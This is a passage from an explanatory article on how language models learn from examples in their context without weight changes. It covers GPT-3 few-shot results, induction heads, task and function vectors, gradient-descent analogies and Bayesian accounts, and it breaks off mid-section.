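# Few-shot learning in language models: changing behaviour without changing weights

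## What does it mean to adapt a language model without changing its weights?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused only by the text in its input, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Few-shot learning is in-context learning from a small number of worked examples. For example, a company that has devised eleven categories for complaints can put a few sorted complaints at the start of the input, and a capable model will usually sort new ones the same way. Examples can also change a model's style and, to some extent, its character.

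### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through a toy case with a vocabulary of three words. Given the text "The dog chased", the model computes a score for each candidate: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The software then draws one word at random using these probabilities, most often "cat", appends it to the text and runs the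 whole computation again on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. Because each step ends in a random draw, the same input can give different outputs, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has adapted. Adaptation should be judged by whether the probabilities have changed.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token through a fixed series of arithmetic operations involving a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights. At each position in the training text, the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In symbols, the goal is to find the weights w that minimize the sum of −log P(next token | text so far; w) over the whole training text. After training, ordinary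 use of the model uses the weights without changing them.

The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next output. It includes instructions, examples, earlier turns of a conversation and any part of the answer the model has already written. Its maximum length, measured in tokens, is called the context window. GPT-3, the 2020 model that made few-shot learning famous, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of print. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists windows of up to a million tokens for its models in 2026. Every worked example has to fit inside the window, so this growth has increased the number of examples people can use.

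Developers build a model in two broad phases. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text produces a base model, which can reliably do nothing except continue text. Given a question, it may well carry on with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent by training it further on examples of good answers, on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and on rewards for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. In the pipeline described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers produced their base model by pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, training on about 100 billion more weighted towards science and reasoning, and extending the context window from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

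Each of these stages changes the weights. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights to suit a task or behaviour, whether the developer does it before release or a customer does it later with their own data. For example, the developers of OLMo 3 7B, an open model included in the comparison in *Represented but misread* (2026), made three versions from a single base. They trained one for explicit step-by-step reasoning, one for conversation, and one by applying reinforcement learning (training by reward) directly to the base. Each version has its own set of weights that somebody has to store and run, whereas adapting a model through its context creates no new set.

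### Same function, different input

Engineers borrow the word "policy" from reinforcement learning. A model's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next output given its context. Write x for the question at hand, c for everything else in the context, y for the output and w for the weights. The policy is then

P(y | c, x; w)

which reads: the probability of output y, given context c and input x, for a model with weights w. The semicolon separates what varies from request to request from what training has fixed. Since y is normally a string of tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ, this probability is a product of the single steps described above, each of the form P(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; w). Krishnamurthy writes in-context learning in almost the same way, with a prompt full of examples in the place of c.

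A policy update replaces the weights w with new weights w′, whereas adding examples leaves w alone and replaces the context c with a longer context c′. The same function computes P(y | c, x; w) and P(y | c′, x; w), but the two distributions can differ greatly. Similarly, f(c, x) = c × x gives 6 when c is 2 and x is 3, and 30 when c changes to 10. A model's behaviour can therefore change without a policy update. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model in use is a fixed map from context to next-token probabilities, and only the conditioning changes as context accumulates.

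In the sense defined here, a model's policy is complete when training ends, and the examples in its context determine which part of it applies. If a model has ten rude replies in its context and answers the next question rudely, someone might loosely say that it "has a new policy". But the same weights already assigned a high probability to a rude reply after ten rude replies, before anyone typed the first one.

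Whether to call this "learning" is partly a matter of taste. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call it learning but not training, because the model gets an answer from the examples without any change to its parameters. Amayuelas and colleagues are stricter and do not count accumulating context as an update to an agent's model of its surroundings, though they leave open whether computation inside the context could be one.

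In some mathematical descriptions, context does seem to alter the parameters. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats context as something that selects adapted parameters θ(c) for the case at hand. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a model's basic building block with context is equivalent to running it without context on slightly altered weights. These altered weights describe a single computation, and the stored weights w do not change.

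### A rule in zero, one and three demonstrations

A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example in the context, usually an input with the desired output. An invented rule shows what demonstrations add, because no model can have met it in training. Let animals that can fly have the label "zem" and animals that cannot fly the label "pol". The first prompt contains no demonstrations:

```
Give each animal its label.
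penguin ->
```

A model can infer from this that some kind of label should follow, but very little else. "Bird" would be a sensible continuation. The model could only produce the right answer, "pol", by luck, however capable it is, because neither its weights nor the context contains the rule.

```
Give each animal its label.
sparrow -> zem
penguin ->
```

One demonstration shows that the answer should be a single short made-up word and that "zem" is a possible label. It doesn't show what "zem" means. The word could refer to birds, small animals, brown animals or flying animals, or it could mean "sparrow" in an invented language. The obvious guess for the penguin is now "zem", which is wrong.

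```
Give each animal its label.
sparrow -> zem
ostrich -> pol
bat -> zem
penguin ->
```

Three demonstrations leave far fewer possible rules. The ostrich has a second label, so "zem" cannot simply mean "bird". "Sparrow" and "ostrich" both have seven letters but different labels, so the rule cannot be the length of the name. The bat is a mammal with the sparrow's label, which suggests that the labels depend on flight and makes "pol" the best answer for the penguin.

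It is still only the best answer, because other rules also fit all three lines. One that fits equally well assigns "pol" to names that begin with a vowel and "zem" to the rest, which would make the penguin "zem". Another sorts by body size, which leaves the penguin somewhere in the middle. Logic alone can't rule out either alternative. A model favours flight over first letters to the extent that its training made flight a more probable basis for sorting animals, so its answer depends on the weights as well as the demonstrations. A fourth line reading "eagle -> zem" would eliminate the vowel rule.

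Demonstrations affect the manner of a model's answers as well as their content. If each labelled animal had come with a compliment to the person asking, the next answer would have been more likely to include one too. A trait is a tendency, such as flattery, caution or a way of speaking, that appears across many different inputs. A persona is a set of traits that fit together as one character.

### GPT-3 and the discovery of few-shot learning

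Before 2020, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was to fine-tune it on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) popularised the alternative of specifying the task in the model's input. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, and then tested it on dozens of tasks under three conditions without changing those weights. In the zero-shot condition, the model got an instruction and no demonstrations. In the one-shot condition it got one demonstration, and in the few-shot condition it got as many as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100.

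The idea was older than the paper, as GPT-2, the previous model in the series, had already answered questions without task-specific training. But it scored only 4% on the Natural Questions test set. GPT-3 differed in scale, being more than 100 times larger. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an outside survey of the field, described the ability as mostly absent in GPT-2. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew.

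| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia questions, no documents to consult | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| Natural Questions: finer-grained factual questions, no documents to consult | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| DROP: questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Removing random symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none reported |

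The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, where the measure (F1) gives partial credit.

GPT-3 answered TriviaQA questions with its weights frozen, using facts already stored in them. Without any demonstrations, it scored 64.3, beating models that other researchers had fine-tuned for this kind of question. Demonstrations added about seven points, raising its score to 71.2, slightly above the 68.0 scored by a fine-tuned system that could look things up.

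The symbol task is better evidence of adaptation. Given a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", the model has to return "succession", and GPT-3 went from nearly always failing to succeeding two times in three. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning the task from the prompt, but acknowledged that they could not be certain the training text contained nothing similar.

On other tasks, demonstrations hardly helped. DROP is the clearest failure in the table, with a few-shot score less than half that of the best fine-tuned model. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, no better than chance, while the best fine-tuned model scored 76.1%. When asked to spell words backwards, GPT-3 got fewer than one in a hundred right, even with 100 demonstrations.

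Demonstrations can also show a model what form its answer should take, as results on LAMBADA suggest. In this test, the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The comparison is rough because the zero-shot prompt had a different layout, but Brown and colleagues offer a persuasive explanation. They argue that a model that only continues text cannot infer from the passage alone that the answer must be exactly one word, and that several fill-in-the-blank examples convey this while a single one does not.

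These results all date from 2020 and come from one base model without post-training. They established that the effect exists and varies greatly from task to task, but they can't be used to predict how current models would score.

### Demonstrations, instructions and facts

Besides demonstrations, a context can contain instructions and facts. The zem and pol rule could have been given to the model as an instruction: "Write zem for animals that can fly and pol for animals that cannot." This would rule out a rule about vowels, which the three demonstrations left possible. Facts can help the model apply a rule. If the animal is a beetle that zoologists named last week, the model may have the rule but lack the information needed to apply it. A line in the context saying that the beetle is flightless supplies that information without explaining what "zem" and "pol" mean. Many products supply facts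 automatically by searching a collection of documents and pasting the relevant passages into the context. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, also leaves the weights unchanged.

People often call all of these prompting, and in the formula they all go into c. One reason to distinguish them is that models learn to use them at different stages of training. Base models readily pick up patterns from demonstrations, whereas dependable instruction-following comes mostly from post-training. However, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that base models also respond to instructions to some degree.

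Demonstrations and instructions also seem to rely on largely different parts of a model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave Llama models the same tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in both forms. They identified the 20 internal components that mattered most for each form and found only four to seven in common, depending on the model. A result about learning from demonstrations may therefore not apply to instructions, even when the answers are similar.

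Instructions and demonstrations leave out different information. Brown and colleagues give the example of asking someone to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash". The request doesn't specify the table's columns, but one sample table would show them. A set of samples may still need a sentence to make its general rule clear, though. Lampinen and colleagues note that instructions alone sometimes do nearly as well as demonstrations, and that combining the two often does better still. They regard few-shot learning as a narrow part of a wider family that also includes explanations and role prompts. One early role prompt introduced the answer as the work of a masterful French translator, and it produced better translations than simple few-shot prompts.

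Contexts can also contain descriptions of tools. A tool is an outside function, such as a search engine or a database, that a model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. Tools matter most for agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it acts, the result enters its context, and it acts again. Its environment is what it acts on, such as a code repository or a suite of office applications. The scaffold, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, is the software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tool calls and stores notes.

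### When the context is cleared

Removing the demonstrations turns c′ back into c. Because the weights w never changed, the probabilities return to exactly what they were, and "zem" is again an improbable string of letters. Krishnamurthy calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless". As van Duijn and colleagues explain, whatever a model has picked up in one call is gone by the next unless someone puts it into the new prompt. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces new weights w′ that affect every conversation until someone replaces them.

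A chat model can use what a user wrote five minutes ago because the application sends it the whole conversation again at every turn. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that when the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the application has the model write a summary to replace it. Anthropic warns that this step, called compaction, may drop details. Demonstrations are especially vulnerable because a summary may reduce three worked examples to one sentence about them, leaving the model with an instruction instead of demonstrations.

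Memory from one conversation to the next works in a similar way. The model writes notes, the scaffold stores them, and the notes go back into the context when a new conversation starts. A preference that a user states on Tuesday can then shape an answer on Thursday without any change to the weights. When a behaviour persists across sessions, the cause may be the stored notes rather than retraining, so the notes are worth checking first. Because these adaptations are stored as text, one set of weights can serve thousands of people at once, each with different demonstrations in the context, without one person's demonstrations affecting another's answers.

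## How can fixed weights produce new behaviour?

Fixed weights can produce new behaviour because they determine how a model combines information from its context, and the context can change. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Training sets the rules by which attention selects this information, but the selection also depends on the text. The same weights can therefore carry out quite different computations after different demonstrations.

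Researchers have traced several of these computations, mostly in small models or on simple tasks, but the results don't yet give a complete explanation. In their survey of language-model theory, *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) count in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to fit into a single theory.

### Attention

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can use earlier results. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each.

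An attention head multiplies the vector at every position by fixed matrices of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values are the information itself. To update the current position, the head compares that position's query with the key at each position so far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula that turns a model's final scores into next-token probabilities. If three positions score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the attention and the others about 11% each. The head's output u is the average of the values v, weighted by these shares α:

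u = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The matrices stay the same from one text to the next, while the shares and the values depend on what the text contains. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, separate the part of this sum that comes from the demonstrations from the part that comes from everything else:

u = w·u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if the demonstrations were hidden, w is the share of attention on the rest of the text, and b is the demonstrations' contribution. As a simplified example, suppose values are single numbers that average 2 in the question and 10 in the demonstrations. With the demonstrations hidden, the head outputs 2. If they are visible and receive 60% of the attention, it outputs 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8.

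The outputs of the heads in a layer then pass through another fixed matrix. Xiong and colleagues show that, for any given input, the demonstrations affect this step exactly as rescaling the matrix and adding a constant vector would. The stored matrix does not change, just as the stored weights do not change in Dherin and colleagues' result, where the demonstrations act like a slight alteration to them.

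### Induction heads

One of the best-understood computations built from attention continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a text contains A B, then other material, then A again, where A and B can be any tokens. An induction head makes B more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Take A to be "Mrs" and B to be "Dursley", as in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, and treat each word as one token. The circuit then works as follows:

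1. At the first "Dursley", a head in an early layer puts most of its attention on the position just before and copies information about "Mrs" into the vector for "Dursley". That vector now holds information about both words.
2. When "Mrs" appears again, a head in a later layer forms a query from it. This head's weights build each key from the information about the *preceding* token, so the query for "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley".
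3. The later head copies the value from "Dursley", which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The same weights work for any pair of tokens, not just "Mrs Dursley", including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore test whether a head is an induction head by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice. When the sequence repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. The circuit normally needs at least two layers, because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

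Exact copying could not answer "penguin ->" in the zem and pol example, since no earlier line contains a penguin. But a head could answer it by attending to an earlier animal that resembles the penguin in the right respect, such as the ostrich, and copying its label. Olsson and colleagues found heads that do something like this in a model with 13 billion weights. They gave it lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the digit depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to a different category. The same head also passed the random-token test. Resemblance depends on the vectors, which depend on training, so the weights can make a head more likely to match animals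 by whether they fly than by their first letter.

To connect induction heads with in-context learning in general, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the training loss) in models with more than one layer. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the right token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same narrow window. During this window, the models also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage. Both earlier uses of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley", so an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

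Two further experiments provided evidence beyond timing. In the first, the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include information about the preceding token, which let one layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they had shown little of before, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In the second, the researchers switched off individual heads (ablation) in small models. In those made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

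This is strong evidence for small models. For large ones, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and relied mainly on correlation, which they acknowledge could have another explanation. For example, the sudden change might happen when a model first learns to combine layers, which would make many other circuits possible as well as induction heads.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Demonstrations also produce a compact representation of the task inside the model. In 2023, two groups independently extracted this representation from one prompt and used it in another.

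Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple -> Red, Lime -> Green, Corn ->", where the expected answer is "Yellow". They hypothesised that the earlier layers work out the task from the demonstrations and the later layers apply it. To test this, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy question, "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. The replacement ensured that the vector could not simply contain the answer for "Corn". They then ran the model on "Corn ->" alone and overwrote the vector at the arrow, in the same layer, with the saved one.

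Across 18 tasks and seven models with up to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. Without the vector, the bare prompts reached only 10–20%. The vector could even override demonstrations. In one test, the examples in the prompt gave the last item in a list, but the inserted vector came from the task of giving the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time. Hendel and colleagues found that "English" was among the top ten words that the French-to-English vector made more likely, although the word had not appeared in the prompt.

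Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They first recorded each head's average output over many prompts for a task. Then they scrambled the answers in the demonstrations, pairing "hot" with "blue" in a task about opposites, for example, which usually made the model do worse. They reran the scrambled prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from the unscrambled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads out of 448 with the largest effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task.

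Adding this vector about a third of the way through the layers makes the model carry out the task without demonstrations. Across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights, from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests included only questions that the models could answer with ten demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of the demonstrations' effect the vector reproduces.

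The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the opening *The word "x", means*, with a real word in place of x, the continuation contained the word's opposite 1.5% of the time. With the antonym vector added, it did so 55.2% of the time. A list of opposites cannot fit in one vector, so the knowledge of which words are opposites must come from the weights. In support of this, the vector has little effect when added in the late layers, which suggests that it triggers a procedure that the later layers carry out.

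### Which heads matter in larger models

Induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors are two different explanations of few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2% for each. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But heads that score high for one behaviour tend to score well above average for the other, so switching off the strongest induction heads also removes some of the function-vector mechanism.

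Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed one kind of head at a time, sparing the top heads of the other kind, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

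Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises because the two groups used the name "in-context learning" for different measures, which don't depend on the same heads. Yin and Steinhardt also tried the older measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th token. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, which induction heads can copy, whereas a few-shot prompt requires the model to apply a rule to a new item.

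Induction heads remain important for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting artificial token sequences. With all their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt's control, this one doesn't separate out heads that do both jobs, but the result makes sense for a task that consists of continuing sequences.

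Some function-vector heads also seem to develop from induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined saved copies of seven models from different stages of training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but the researchers never saw a change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one. Saved copies alone can't confirm this, so researchers would need to block induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

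### Tasks that do not fit in one vector

The early experiments mostly used tasks with one-word answers and a simple rule. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the method can fail when two such tasks are combined. With a task vector, Llama 7B correctly turned lower-case letters into capitals 91% of the time, and capitals into lower-case letters 99% of the time. When it had to do both, so that "a" should become "A" and "B" should become "b", it got every answer right with ten demonstrations but only 55% with a task vector. It usually gave the right letter, but often in the wrong case.

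Dong and colleagues argue that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the original ones. In a simplified transformer, one demonstration can only specify a mapping whose outputs are all multiples of a single vector. Suppose such a mapping has to turn x into y and y back into x. Then x and y are both multiples of that vector, and the mapping can only multiply them by some number c. Applying it twice multiplies by c², which must equal 1, so c is 1 or −1 and y is x or −x. This leaves only copying and a kind of reversal, which were the exceptions in the experiment. The task vector scored 98% on copying letters and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% with demonstrations.

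Xiong and colleagues found larger failures on tasks where the answer depends on the whole input, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates from it. For comparison, they recorded the quantities w and b from the attention formula at every head, in every layer and at several kinds of position, averaged them over a set of prompts, and applied them to new prompts without demonstrations. They call this set of adjustments a task operator. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

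| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating words | 2 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 71 |
| Converting to capitals | 0 | 88 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0 | 6 | 6 | 52 | 48 |
| Removing duplicates | 0 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 38 |

Each task had 128 test questions, so the operator's apparent lead over real demonstrations on reversal is four questions. The larger gaps are more informative. A single vector restores much of the demonstrations' effect on translation and capitals, but almost none of it on reversal.

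The reason seems to be where in the prompt the demonstrations have their effect. In a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, Xiong and colleagues applied the adjustments only at the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the arrow. This was enough for translation and capitals, but accuracy on reversal was 8%, compared with 39% when they also adjusted the positions of the input and the answer. So for harder tasks, demonstrations change how the model processes the question itself, and a summary stored at one position cannot replace that.

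### Attention as a step of gradient descent

A third line of work compares reading demonstrations with training. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, measures the error on some examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that a simplified form of attention can produce the same result as one step of gradient descent, with the demonstrations as training data.

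Suppose the demonstrations are pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is which number goes with 3. Ordinary training might fit the model "prediction = m × x", where m is a single adjustable number, by reducing the error, defined as half the sum of the squared differences between predictions and answers. Starting from m = 0, one step of gradient descent adds the step size times the sum of each x times its y. That sum is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, so with a step size of 0.2, m becomes 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

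Linear attention gets there without m. It leaves out the exponential formula and uses the raw scores as weights. Let each demonstration's x be the key and its y the value, and let the 3 be the query. The score for each demonstration is its key times the query, and the output, scaled by 0.2, is

0.2 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

The two calculations contain the same products in a different order. Training adds up the x·y terms to get a new m, then multiplies m by the question. Attention multiplies each demonstration by the question, then adds up the results, so it never stores the "learned" number 2.

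One step is enough here only because 0.2 is the ideal step size for these examples. With a step size of 0.1, the first step would give m = 1 and a prediction of 3, and a second step would give m = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. A transformer can take more steps by using more layers. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that one step is the best a single layer of linear attention can do on certain random problems of this type.

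Experiments also provide evidence that trained transformers use methods like this. Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer specifically to solve such number problems from demonstrations. According to Zewe's MIT article *Solving a machine-learning mystery* (2023), they proved that a transformer can store a small linear model in its internal vectors and update it with a simple learning algorithm. They also read the solution out of the trained network's internal vectors.

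These results prove that fixed weights can implement a learning procedure, but for three reasons they don't show that large language models do so when they read a few-shot prompt. First, von Oswald and colleagues chose the attention weights to make the equivalence work, which doesn't show that training on ordinary text would find such weights. Hendel and colleagues point out that experiments in this area typically train transformers from scratch on elementary problems such as fitting a line.

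The second is that real models mostly use the exponential formula. With the same keys, values and query, ordinary attention would give the two demonstrations 5% and 95% of the weight and output about 3.9. It could never output 6, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 must lie between them. Other parts of a transformer might compensate, but the equivalence is no longer exact.

The third is that the right answer doesn't show which method the model used. A model that recognised "double the number" from its training would also answer 6. Dong and colleagues found that information flows through real language models in roughly the pattern that their simplified model predicts. It flows first from each demonstration to its answer, then from all the answers to the final arrow. Many procedures would need that flow, though, so it is weak evidence for gradient descent in particular.

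### How the training data decides between mechanisms

Whether a transformer works out a rule from its context or recognises one from its training can depend on how varied its training data was. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using a setting simple enough to trace every step. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains. A Markov chain moves among a set of states, ten in this case, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities. The network had to predict the next state without being told which chain had generated the sequence. They varied the number of different chains in the training data.

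Two circuits emerged that use the order of the states. One is a statistical version of the induction head. Its first layer records which state came before each position. The second layer finds all earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. If state 3 has appeared five times and state 7 followed it four times, the circuit predicts 7 with a probability of about 80%. This works for any chain, including new ones, but it needs a sequence long enough to give reliable counts.

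Gibson and colleagues call the other circuit a task recognition head. It converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages these vectors over the whole sequence to produce a task vector, which identifies the training chain the sequence probably came from. A feed-forward network in the second layer then combines this vector with the current state to retrieve the right probabilities from the weights. This circuit can predict well from a shorter sequence, but in this form it fails on chains that were not in the training data. When the experimenters took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network processed another chain's sequence, the predictions followed the first chain's probabilities. Hendel and colleagues had seen the same kind of override in language models. Further tests suggest that the vector encodes how probable each known chain is,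 as expected under a Bayesian account of in-context learning.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network developed the recognition circuit and never generalized to new chains. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it first developed an induction head and generalized, but with enough further training it switched to recognition and stopped generalizing. Above about 7,000, the induction head appears to be permanent. The upper figure is an extrapolation, because the switch takes longer as the number of chains approaches it. A second method of estimating it gave about 5,000.

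The lower threshold arises because memorization and the induction head compete during training. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, but the time an induction head needs to form doesn't depend on their number. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the subsequent training, and the other stalls. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit formed. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the formation of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing. Right at the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with one circuit or the other, with few cases in between.

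The length of the training sequences also affects the race, because an induction head takes longer to form on longer sequences. Estimates of how much longer vary with the set-up. In one simplified version of their model, Gibson and colleagues find that the formation time grows somewhat more slowly than the sequence length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that it grows with the square of the length in a different minimal task.

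The upper threshold depends on how many tables of probabilities the network can store, which is limited mainly by the size of the task vector and the power of the feed-forward network that decodes it. Gibson and colleagues found that, in a simplified network without an induction head, a circuit based on a task vector can also learn to handle new chains if the vector is large enough and the training data varied enough. Finding a task vector in a large language model therefore does not prove that the model is only recognising something from its training. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 come from a tiny network with ten possible states and have no direct counterpart in a model trained on trillions of tokens of text. Nobody has yet traced a full task recognition circuit in such a model.

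## Do the examples teach something new or pick out something the model already knows?

Examples can do both. On familiar tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, they mostly show a model which task to do and what form the answers should take. When a rule is new, capable models can often work it out from the examples, but less reliably.

Since GPT-3, researchers have argued about how much demonstrations teach a model and how much they select from what it already knows. On the selection view, a model learns an enormous number of tasks in training, and demonstrations only identify the one at hand. On the learning view, a model can acquire a rule from its context that its training never contained. *Illusion or Algorithm?* describes the divide as between memorization of vast amounts of data and a genuine symbolic algorithm. This matters in practice because if demonstrations only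 select, no number of them will help with a task that training didn't cover. The small networks that Gibson and colleagues trained could develop either kind of circuit, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't determine which one a model uses.

### Selection as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the selection view into mathematical form. They suppose that every training document follows a hidden pattern, which they call a latent concept. The pattern of a short biography, for example, is a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such documents better if it infers the concept from the first few sentences, and it can then infer the concept behind the examples in a prompt in the same way. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the line "Marie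 Curie was" should continue with "Polish".

Write c for the demonstrations, x for the question, y for the output and θ for a latent concept. The probability of an output is then an average over concepts:

P(y | c, x) = Σ P(y | θ, c, x) · P(θ | c, x), summed over all θ

The first factor is the probability of the output if θ is the right concept. The second is the weight that θ deserves after the model has read the prompt. (Xie and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum, because concepts may vary continuously.) Bayes' rule gives the weight:

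P(θ | c, x) ∝ P(c, x | θ) · P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the prior, or how common the concept was in training, and P(c, x | θ) is the probability of the prompt under that concept. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

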